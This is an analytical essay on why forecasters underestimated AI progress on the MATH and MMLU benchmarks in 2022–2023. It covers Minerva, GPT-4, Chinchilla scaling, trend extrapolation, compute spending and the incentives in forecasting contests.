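Part of Minerva's lead over the old GPT-2 record was progress that other models had already made without anyone publishing a score. OpenAI's davinci-002 gives some idea of the size of that part, since it scored 19.1% without voting or Google's special training. Its lead over the old record was 28% of Minerva's in percentage points, or 44% in log-odds. If voting had doubled its odds of a correct answer, as it did Minerva's, it would have scored about 32%, but nobody published that test.

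The forecasters may not have been able to find a 19% model in August 2021, because OpenAI released davinci-002 after the contest and trained it differently from the original GPT-3. It is unclear how well the 2020 GPT-3 would have done on MATH if it had written out its working. Only part of the unmeasured ability can have existed when the forecasters made their predictions.

Before Minerva, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, had tested such models on just 90 MATH problems. They drew 15 from each of the seven subjects except geometry. According to the June 2022 version of their paper, text-davinci-002 solved 25.5% of the problems. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, wrote a program for each problem and ran it to get the answer. It solved 72.2% this way, and 81.1% after further attempts.

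These scores are hard to compare with Minerva's. The sample had only 90 problems, so the standard error is nearly five points, and Lewkowycz and colleagues point out that Drori's group also changed how some questions were worded. The 81.1% has a more serious flaw, because the method kept trying new prompts until the program produced the correct answer, which requires knowing the answer. The 72.2% avoids this, but a program can sometimes use brute force in place of insight. One sampled problem is to count the four-digit numbers divisible by 11 whose digits add up to 9, and a computer can check all 9,000 four-digit numbers. Even so, the paper is evidence that existing models could score higher than Minerva's 50.3% with the right tools.

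Later work found a similar gap in a much smaller model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, tested LLaMA-2, a general model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Its first answer was right on 7.9% of MATH problems, close to the 2021 record, but at least one of 256 answers was right on 72.0%. The 72.0% figure overstates the model's ability, because picking out the right answer requires an answer key and a model can get lucky in 256 attempts. When Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at problems that Minerva had solved exactly once in 256 attempts, they judged the reasoning to be wrong in about 30% of those solutions. But Li and colleagues then raised LLaMA-2's score to 40.6% through further training, passing the mark for which the 2021 trend required 10³⁵ parameters.

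A benchmark score reflects both how capable a model is and how hard people have tried to get good answers out of it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more computing power in training would be needed to match the gains from techniques that developers add afterward, such as better prompts and ways of choosing among several solutions. Most of the techniques they reviewed improved results as much as a more than fivefold increase would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold one. Where a technique involved further training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Such gains can arrive within weeks of a good idea, and a trend fitted to model size doesn't include them. In 2021, MATH was a few months old and almost nobody had applied these techniques to it,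 so unusually large gains of this kind were still to come.

### From 50.3% to 69.6%

The 2023 record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a paper by a team at OpenAI. The team started with the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical problems, solutions and discussions. This dataset was much smaller than Minerva's but more strictly filtered. They then had the model solve MATH training problems and trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. This final training was meant only to make the model put each step on a separate line. With majority voting over 1,860 solutions per problem, the model scored 69.6%.

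The paper was mainly about a better way to choose among solutions. Human labelers had marked about 800,000 individual steps in the model's solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. The team used these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A five-step solution with 0.95 at every step scores 0.77, but if one step drops to 0.1, the solution scores 0.08. The system submits the answer from the highest-scoring solution, so it can choose a right answer that appears in only a few of a hundred attempts, which voting would miss.

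This method scored 78.2%, but the result broke the contest's rule against training on the test set. To give the labelers enough problems, Lightman and colleagues had moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the reward model's training data. They measured all their scores on the remaining 500, which gives the 69.6% a standard error of about two points. Excluding the result was right under the rules, but the reward model also beat voting, by 72.9% to 61.3%, on physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams published after GPT-4's original training data was assembled. In July 2022, Steinhardt's group had named a better alternative to voting as the most promising source of further progress. Lightman and colleagues found one within a year, but the official record did not include their result.

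Steinhardt has estimated where the gain between Minerva and the counted GPT-4 result came from:

| Source | Points |
|---|---|
| Better balance between GPT-4's size and the amount of text it trained on | +4 |
| Larger model than Minerva | +5 |
| More training data overall | +2 |
| Training on its own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| Less additional mathematical text than Minerva had | −1 |
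| Total | +18 |

The actual gain was 19.3 points. The listed estimates are informed guesses, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the contents of its training data. Those for size and balance extrapolate from Minerva, which gained about 7 points with voting when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters. The largest estimate, 8 points, comes from an experiment on a different test, GSM8K, where training a model on its own solutions raised its score from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues did not expect that step to teach their model anything, and they did not report a score without it. If it contributed less than 8 points, more of the gain must have come from GPT-4 itself. Voting over 1,860 solutions instead of 64 may also have added a point or two, which is not included in the list.

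If the estimates are roughly right, about 11 of the 18 points came from GPT-4 being a better general model than PaLM. In the first year, replacing GPT-2 with PaLM added only 1.9 points, and nearly all the rest of the gain came from training on mathematical text and voting among sampled answers. Developers can keep building better general models, but they could get the gain from introducing those two methods only once.

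## Why did MMLU scores outrun the forecast, and could a trend line have predicted them?

Each model in the table is a general language model that read five solved examples and then answered the exam question. These models set the MMLU records without anything like the extra mathematical text and the voting among many solutions used for the MATH records.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | MMLU |
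|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | unpublished | unpublished | about 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 86.4% |

Training operations are the additions and multiplications performed during training. A common rule of thumb is that their number equals 6 × parameters × tokens. For every token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that parameter. A commenter on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* estimated the figure for GPT-4.

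Between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, the MMLU score rose by 23.6 points while training compute less than doubled. Between Chinchilla and GPT-4, the score rose by another 18.9 points with about 30 times as much compute. The first-year underprediction was therefore mostly due to DeepMind's more efficient use of compute, while the second-year underprediction probably had more to do with the amount OpenAI used.

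### Why the smaller model won

DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with about the same amount of compute and on the same collection of text, MassiveText. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as many tokens. It scored higher than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, the same on two, and lower on college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Three of those four subjects involve calculation or formal reasoning, so general improvements helped least on questions that resemble MATH.

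Training compute depends on parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised favoring size. They calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Most developers then built larger models but kept training them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

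Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice by training more than 400 models. In one experiment, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes within each, giving the smaller ones more text. They then compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Very small models could not make full use of the text, and very large ones used up the budget before training on enough of it, so models of intermediate size had the lowest loss.

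As the compute budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of training text grew at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each was about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10). Gopher's budget was almost 200 times the largest one in this experiment. Extrapolating that far, the team estimated that the best model for Gopher's budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, and it built Chinchilla at the top of that range.

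Hoffmann and colleagues trace the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan's team trained its models. During training, developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to a model, on a schedule planned for a certain amount of text. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every model and measured results partway through. A model stopped halfway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end there, so these measurements understated what a model could learn from a given amount of text. Many of the team's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

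Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the part that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third the cost of having too little text. The formula gives these values for the three models:

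| Model | Too few parameters | Too little text | Sum, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 0.312 |
| Gopher | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little text. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, which added 0.031 to the loss, but its additional text removed 0.088. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have had a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, because the text term alone is 0.251. That difference is too small to rely on, but it shows that developers had little to gain from adding only parameters.

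### How Gopher beat GPT-3

The formula explains Chinchilla's lead over Gopher much better than Gopher's lead over GPT-3. Gopher had 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on the same number of tokens, which lowers the predicted loss by only 0.009. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.057 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU. At that rate, Gopher should have scored about one point higher than GPT-3, but it scored 16.1 points higher.

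Better training text is a plausible explanation for much of the rest. In the announcement *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) credit the progress of Gopher and similar models partly to larger and more diverse datasets. A weakness of the comparison is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained on DeepMind's text, so it may not describe GPT-3 well.

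OpenAI may also have improved its models' MMLU scores without a larger training run. The commenter who estimated GPT-4's training operations gave the same figure for GPT-3.5 as for the original GPT-3, but GPT-3.5 scored 70% on MMLU, 26 points higher. If the estimate is right, the gain came from changes in the training text and in the training done after the main run.

"Scaling" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the first year's gains on MMLU. The improvements were general rather than aimed at the test, but most of them did not come from more computing power.

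### Extrapolating scores from scale

Before the contest began, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) tried to predict test scores from scale. It used the GPT-3 paper's results for eight models of different sizes on more than 20 tests in 11 categories. The tests did not include MMLU.

Finnveden rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result, and plotted the scores against each model's loss. Kaplan's formulas gave the model size, amount of text and computing power needed to reach a lower loss. Finnveden extended the scores with straight lines and with S-curves, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, and flatten near the top.

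The resulting forecast was that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousandfold increase in training operations, and that a 100,000-fold to millionfold increase would more likely than not be enough. Finnveden expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce the cost, and warned that a sudden rise in spending could cause a sudden rise in scores.

PaLM was the first real check on the S-curve trend. By the rule of thumb above, its training took about eight times as many operations as GPT-3's. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden found that its average score was right on the trend. Individual categories were less predictable. PaLM was above trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and below trend on factual questions and on filling in missing words.

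This success is less impressive than it sounds. Finnveden called the weighting of the tests "totally arbitrary" and gave no average error in points. Two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend fitted to GPT-3, so an exact match might mean that progress was slightly disappointing. The check also used PaLM's actual size and training data, so it tested whether scale predicts scores without testing whether anyone could have forecast that scale.

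A larger study, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023), did include MMLU and measure the error. It covered 36 models of 11 designs, and the largest model used about 100,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and training text, then fitted an S-curve of scores against loss. To test the method, he hid the results of the most powerful models, fitted the curve to the others, and compared its predictions with the hidden scores.

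The S-curve's predictions across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew for predictions further ahead. Individual tasks were harder to predict than whole benchmarks. The error was under 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some.

Six points is a smaller error than the contest's MMLU misses of 10.4 and 23.0 points, but the comparison is unfair to the forecasters. Owen's method took the computing power of the models it was predicting as an input, and it could use several years of language model results. Epoch AI also notes that the method needs some earlier progress, because low scores give little indication of where a steep rise will begin.

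### What a trend line would have given in 2021

That limitation was severe for MMLU in August 2021. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 had scored about as well as guessing, and only the full-size version had scored clearly better, so a forecaster could have drawn many different curves through the results.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. The comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* gives a score of 27.9% and 1.32 × 10²¹ training operations for RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook. Two simple curves can be drawn through RoBERTa and GPT-3:

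- The commenter's approach follows the share of wrong answers, which was 72.1% for RoBERTa and 56.1% for GPT-3. It fell by a factor of 1.29 while operations rose by a factor of about 240. A power law assumes that every further 240-fold increase reduces it by the same factor.
- An S-curve can start at 25%, the score from guessing. After correcting for guessing, RoBERTa knew about 4% of the answers and GPT-3 about 25%. The log-odds of those shares then rise by the same amount for each tenfold increase in operations.

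Suppose that a forecaster had somehow known exactly how much computing power Chinchilla and GPT-4 would use. The two curves would have given these predictions:

| | Chinchilla | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 45% | 53% |
| S-curve above guessing | 47% | 71% |
| Contest forecast for that June | 57.1% | 63.4% |
| Actual score | 67.5% | 86.4% |

For 2022, both curves do worse than the contest's forecasters. They predict almost no improvement, because computing power barely doubled and the curves don't account for better training text or a better balance between text and model size. For 2023, the S-curve beats the forecasters by about eight points but is still 15 points too low. The power law is 33 points too low.

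Two points are very little data for fitting a curve, and RoBERTa differs from GPT-3 in design as well as scale. But a forecaster in 2021 had little else to use. The only higher score, UnifiedQA's 48.9%, came from a much smaller model, so including it would have made the relation between scale and scores look even weaker.

The same curves give very different results with GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-3. The power law then predicts 84% for GPT-4, about two points too low, while the S-curve predicts 97%, about ten points too high. By late 2022, a forecaster could have predicted GPT-4's score fairly well this way, given a good guess at its computing power and a lucky choice of curve. This was not possible in August 2021 because GPT-3.5 did not exist yet.

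So a trend line probably would not have corrected the 2021 forecasts. Its main advantage would have been to make the assumptions explicit: how fast computing power would grow, how much more performance developers would get from each operation, and which curve related the combined effect to MMLU scores. Finnveden had at least quantified the second assumption in 2020, and would not have been surprised if methods became 10 to 100 times as efficient within five years.

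### How much would labs spend?

A forecast based on scale also requires a forecast of budgets. At the prices Finnveden used in 2020, a billion dollars bought 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so training a model with GPT-4's estimated number of operations would have cost about $70 million. One team in the XPT cited a cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3. To foresee GPT-4, a forecaster in 2021 therefore had to expect someone to spend about 15 times as much within two years.

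Participants in the Hypermind contest seem to have expected the computing power used in the largest machine learning experiments to keep growing at close to the pace OpenAI reported in 2018, doubling about every three and a half months. At that pace, it would grow nearly 80-fold over the 22 months to June 2023, more than the estimated 55-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The contest's questions about computing power covered machine learning in general, so the answers do not show what participants assumed about language models. But they suggest that the low MMLU forecasts did not come from expecting computing power to stagnate.

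Forecasters in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, were much more cautious. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares their answers with Ajeya Cotra's. In 2020, Cotra had assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. The median superforecaster expected $35 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million, so by that estimate spending had passed the superforecasters' median more than a year before the forecast's deadline. Cotra's figure was far above Epoch AI's estimate, and by 2022 she had become less confident in it.

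Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* collects the forecasters' written reasons. One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset any desire for larger models, or thought budget cuts at Meta and Google would reach AI research. Those who gave higher figures pointed to competition between rich companies with strong reasons to sell AI products.

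Some forecasters expected less spending because of Chinchilla. They argued that there wouldn't be enough text to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and one team predicted that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla".

This argument confuses the best model for a given compute budget with the best budget. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that Gopher was too large for the compute used to train it, but their results also implied that a company with more compute should train a larger model on more text. They estimated that 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, would be the best size for 6.7 times Gopher's compute, and a trillion parameters for 221 times. The worry about text was more reasonable, since the trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Chinchilla.

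Discussion did not correct these low estimates. Planned Obsolescence reports that both superforecasters and experts ended up expecting the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A commenter there points out that the experts started much higher and lowered their forecasts after talking with the others, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

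For MMLU in 2023, this kind of mistake would have mattered less than the choice of curve. At 2020 prices, $35 million buys about half of GPT-4's estimated operations. On the S-curve through RoBERTa and GPT-3, that lowers the prediction from 71% to 66%, while the two curves differ by 18 points.

Over longer periods, assumptions about spending matter much more because growth compounds. The XPT superforecasters' answers for 2024 to 2050 imply that spending grows by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range, based on past trends, was 34% to 91%. At 11% a year spending takes more than six years to double, and at 34% it takes less than two and a half. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that forecasters should start by assuming that recent growth in computing power and investment will continue, then look for reasons it might not. Many XPT forecasters had instead started from the cost of existing projects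 and applied what one team called "a modest multiplier".

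## Were the forecasters careless, or was the progress hard to foresee?

A trend line would not have done much better than the Hypermind participants, but they may still have been careless. They had little money at stake, the software restricted their answers, and one of them later called the site's forecasters poorly informed about AI. Steinhardt considered most of these objections when he reviewed the first year, and still concluded that the progress was surprising.

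### Small prizes

Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool across four deadlines. Steinhardt calculated that, with 60 to 70 participants, this averaged about $80 per person per benchmark, or $20 per question. The average was lower for the first year because later deadlines paid more, with the whole contest paying $3,000 for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. If the six questions shared the 2022 money equally, that year's MATH question was worth $500, or about $8 per participant. A good forecaster could expect more than the average, but probably not enough to justify reading the MATH paper carefully.

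The prize pool was also fixed, so participants could only win more at each other's expense. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, complained at the time that this discouraged people from explaining their reasoning, and that the question pages contained very little discussion. A participant who had noticed that larger models do better when they write out their working would have had a reason to keep quiet about it. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he was curious how the forecasters had reached their MATH numbers, but there is little record of their reasoning, which makes them hard to judge afterward.

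Low pay cannot be the whole explanation, because the two vision benchmarks had the same prizes and their forecasts were good. But a quick forecast may have been enough for those benchmarks. Lifland thought the contest largely tested skill at extending trends and drawing a probability curve around them, which takes a few minutes and works as long as the trend continues. MATH had no trend to extend, only the results in one paper, so a lack of effort may have hurt the MATH forecasts most.

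### The cap on uncertainty

Hypermind's software set a maximum standard deviation for each forecast, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. When Lifland published his forecasts in 2021, he told readers to look mainly at the medians, because he would have made all the distributions wider if he could. In his notes on the MMLU question, he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???"

How much the cap could have mattered depends on how wide a forecast needed to be. In a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median:

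- On MMLU, the 2022 result was 10.4 points above the forecast. A standard deviation of 6.3 points would have put it exactly at the 95th percentile.
- On MATH, the result was 37.6 points above the forecast, which would have required a standard deviation of 23 points. With a median of 12.7%, that curve would put 29% of its probability on scores below zero.

So the cap might explain why the MMLU result fell outside the 90% interval, but no sensible bell curve around 12.7% would have included the MATH result. Lifland reached a similar conclusion after the results came in. He gave a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his interval, and thought it might have brought the result inside the crowd's too. On MATH, he had not used the full width available, and he was 90% sure that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile whatever the interface.

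He did want a differently shaped forecast for MATH. Metaculus lets forecasters combine several curves, so they can add a small chance of a very different result. A forecaster could put 90% of the probability on a bell curve centered at 12%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and spread the other 10% evenly between 20% and 100% in case somebody finds a much better method. The median would be 12.7%, the same as the crowd's, but 50.3% would then be at the 94th percentile, just inside the 90% interval.

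A forecaster who gave a breakthrough just a 10% chance could therefore have been as pessimistic as the crowd about the most likely result without being surprised by Minerva. Lifland doubts that he would have given a breakthrough that much probability, even with better software.

The cap also doesn't explain why the medians were too low. One participant suspected that Hypermind's display was partly responsible, because it plotted current scores and may have anchored poorly informed forecasters to them. This is a guess, and the other forecasts don't support it well. Anchoring should have made all of them too low, but the one for adversarial CIFAR-10 was too high. The crowd also expected the MATH record to rise from 6.9% to 52% in four years, so at least its longer-range forecasts did not stay close to the current score.

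### Forecasters with better pay and better records

Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast to which these objections don't apply. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its strong track record and interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used a different tool, Elicit, which let it draw any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

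The Hypermind crowd's central estimate for 2025, a year earlier, was 52%. The group with more money, more freedom and more interest in AI was more pessimistic.

Lifland also expected slower progress than the crowd on MATH, MMLU and every other question about the speed of progress. He had one of the best records of any public forecaster, ranking first on the forecasting site INFER and ninth on Metaculus, yet he finished the contest's first year 70th out of 146. In 2021 he had argued that Steinhardt, who also expected slower progress than the crowd, gave too much weight to a crowd that anyone could join. The crowd's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were closer to the results than either man's.

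These checks overlap, because Lifland belonged to Samotsvety and people who forecast together tend to share assumptions. Still, they are strong evidence against the idea that the contest simply attracted the wrong people, since more careful forecasters should have come closer to the result if carelessness had been the main problem.

Steinhardt's opinion of the participants has become less favorable. In his 2022 review, he argued that they could not be lacking any obvious expertise, since they had done better than he had. He was more critical in the discussion of Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which began on December 20, 2025. Having by then seen their second round of forecasts too, he wrote that the participants "seemed not super good at AI questions", or else had not tried hard enough. But he added that the very good, AI-focused forecasters he had used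 as a check had also been surprised, so his criticism does not show that the result was easy to foresee.

Steinhardt was answering a comment in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that argued nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. As evidence, the commenter said that advisers to Open Philanthropy had earned unusually large returns by betting on faster progress than financial markets expected. The comment gives no figures, and a few successful investments could be luck. But if the commenter is right, the Hypermind participants made the same mistake as investors with far more than $20 at stake.

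AI may also be harder to forecast than most subjects. Open Philanthropy's review of Metaculus cites a March 2023 analysis that found larger squared errors in the site's forecasts on a set of AI questions than in its forecasts in general. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) lists reasons why excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Those reasons justify caution about predictions for 2060, but they do not excuse the first-year misses, because the forecasts for June 2022 were made less than a year ahead.

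### How quickly new benchmarks fall

Lifland's review of what went wrong led him to shorten his AI timeline. He named two mistakes he made in forecasting both MATH and MMLU. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 drew attention to language models, and he gave too little weight to the base rate, meaning how quickly scores had usually risen on earlier language benchmarks.

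Owain Evans, an AI researcher, made a similar criticism soon after the 2022 results. He pointed out that few people had tried MATH and that GPT-2 had scored below 15% on nearly every subject and difficulty level. Perhaps GPT-2 did not understand the questions, or was so bad at arithmetic that it had no chance on most of them. In the second case, a model that could reliably do arithmetic and elementary algebra could suddenly solve many more problems. Evans acknowledged that he was speaking in hindsight, but thought forecasters should have given more than a 5% chance of reaching 80%, while still treating a score above 95% as very unlikely. That forecast has a much longer tail than the example above, which gives only a 2.5% chance of a score over 80%.

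Evans's example of a base rate is LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. The gain in log-odds was 2.50, almost the same as the 2.61 on MATH. The starting score came from choosing a capitalized word from the passage at random, so it mostly showed that nobody had found a good method yet.

Lifland's example is SuperGLUE, on which he says systems passed the human score in about a year and a half. It took closer to 20 months, from the benchmark's release in May 2019 to around the start of 2021. Both examples are sound, but Evans and Lifland chose them after the jump in MATH scores, and two fast cases don't show how often progress is that fast.

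Forecasters could have looked at more cases in 2021. The 2021 paper on Dynabench, a project for building benchmarks that keep changing, includes a graph of progress on several older benchmarks. Steinhardt's group consulted it in July 2022 and noticed that benchmarks often show huge gains immediately and slower gains later. According to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, the whole exercise took one hour of a group meeting, so looking up base rates took little time.

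The same exercise included a way to estimate the chance that no new record-setting paper would appear. The group counted six language model papers since the start of 2019 that had set records on a broad range of tests, about 1.7 a year. In August 2021 the count would have been three in about 2.6 years. At that pace, a forecaster would have expected one more by the end of June 2022. If such papers arrive at random, the chance of none is e⁻¹, about 37%. A team working specifically on mathematics could also set a record on MATH, as Google's did.

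#### Two systematic studies

The largest study of how benchmark records develop came out in November 2022, too late for the contest. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, took results from Papers With Code, a public database of benchmark scores. They found 1,079 series of record scores with at least five entries over at least a year, and used a program to sort them by shape:

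| Shape of the series | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise to near the highest score, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

Fewer than half of the series followed the steady path that trend extrapolation assumes. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is "rather unpredictable" and prone to sudden bursts. On that evidence, a narrow forecast would be a mistake for almost any benchmark, especially one with a single published result.

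The shares are only rough base rates, however. Each series is measured against its own highest score, so a benchmark that rose quickly from 20% to 30% and then stopped would count as an early rise. The team estimated that the database contained only about a third of record-setting results, and missing results can make gradual progress look like a jump. The study also covers computer vision, which accounts for most of the benchmarks.

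Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied only text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the scores of its five best models are too close to tell the models apart reliably. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The small difference suggests that many benchmarks stop being useful within two years.

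This too is weaker support for Lifland and Evans than it first appears. A benchmark can count as saturated when the five best models all have similarly low scores, so saturation doesn't always mean that models have solved it. The categories also depend on the method. When Akhtar and colleagues changed one setting at a time, between 18% and 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. They also studied models several generations later than those of 2021.

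Neither study measures how often the record on a new language benchmark goes from below 10% to around 50% in about a year, which is what a forecaster needed to know in August 2021. It has happened at least twice, on LAMBADA and MATH. From this evidence, one chance in ten, as in the example above, seems like a reasonable guess, and the crowd gave it much less. The crowd's low median was an understandable mistake that better forecasters also made, but its confidence that the score would stay below 20% was harder to justify, even given what people knew at the time.

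### What machine learning researchers expected

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the contest's participants. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do, and he had been somewhat worried about this himself. He also said he expected somewhat faster progress than the median researcher did, and some of his students thought he expected much faster progress. Since he expected slower progress than the participants did, the median researcher presumably expected even slower progress.

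That argument relies on Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues, none of whom had given him a numerical forecast. He later explained that the expert opinions he had in mind in 2022 came from informal hallway conversations. Such remarks take little effort, and nobody checks them. He came to think that experts forecast better when they have to write down probabilities and have some incentive to get them right. So there is little basis for saying how wrong researchers as a group were in 2021. We know only that some who knew MATH well, including two of the people behind it, did not expect a 50% score soon.

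<br>

The researchers with the best information may also have been unable to share it. One participant in the later Hypermind forecasts and the XPT did not answer the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Public forecasts leave out what such people know, so they may make progress look more surprising than it was to the laboratories.

### Who expected more

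The best-known forecast of faster progress, Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", appeared in August 2021, the same month as the contest. Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described how AI might develop over the next five years. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) credited him with getting it "all right", apart from some exceptions. For example, he placed United States restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. AI also beat people at the board game Diplomacy earlier than he had written.

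This is an impressive record, but the praise calls for some caution because the episode was introducing a newer scenario that Kokotajlo had helped to write. His success also differs from correctly predicting a test score. A story about the next five years commits its author to a general direction and some dated events. It does not give a probability that the MATH record will exceed 50% by next June, so nobody can check whether Minerva would have fallen inside Kokotajlo's 90% interval. Many people were also writing about the future of AI, so some were likely to be right about its general direction.

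Yudkowsky, who had warned about the dangers of AI since long before 2021, was less specific. He had told Cotra that her timeline for transformative AI was too long, but also insisted that neither of them knew when it would come. Someone with this view might have been less surprised by rapid progress on MATH, but the view did not imply a date for a score of 50%.

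## Did forecasts made after the first miss still fall short?

In July 2022, within weeks of the first results, several groups forecast the June 2023 records. They knew that Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH and Chinchilla 67.5% on MMLU, and that the 2021 forecasts had been much lower. The table shows their median forecasts. The figures come from *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, except the one for Metaculus users on MMLU, which comes from a comment on it.

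| Median forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind participants | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus users | 74% | about 83% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt and the Metaculus users forecast well. Both expected slightly more progress on MATH than happened, and both were three or four points too low on MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus users did slightly better than he did because they were closer on MMLU. He excluded a MATH result of 78.2% because of its training data, but his forecast would have held up even if he had counted it, since it would have been at about the 64th percentile.

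Metaculus users could keep revising their forecasts, but on MATH the revisions made them less accurate. The last forecast Metaculus recorded for June 2023 had a median of 76.3%, which was too high. The result was below 70.7%, an outcome to which the forecast gave only a 25% chance. On MMLU the last median was 86.6%, almost exactly right, but by then GPT-4's score had been public for months.

### The Hypermind crowd's second miss

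The MATH result fell inside the Hypermind participants' range, but the MMLU result was far outside it for the second year in a row, 13.9 points above their median. Steinhardt had written in July 2022 that their 72.5% median seemed too low. His reason was that Chinchilla held the MMLU record, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 science, technology, engineering and mathematics subjects, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would gain 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%, which was already higher than the crowd's forecast for June 2023.

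Participants could revise their forecasts until August 14, four weeks after Steinhardt published this argument. One of them later wondered whether some people had entered forecasts in 2021 and never updated them. By the summer of 2022, the record was already above the crowd's 2021 forecast of 63.4% for June 2023, so any forecasts left unchanged since 2021 would have pulled the median down.

The forecasts look stranger when converted into gains. The table shows the rise in log-odds each forecast implied from June 2022 to June 2023.

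| Gain over the year, in log-odds | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecast, August 2021 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hypermind forecast, July 2022 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Steinhardt's forecast, July 2022 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Actual | 0.82 | 1.12 |

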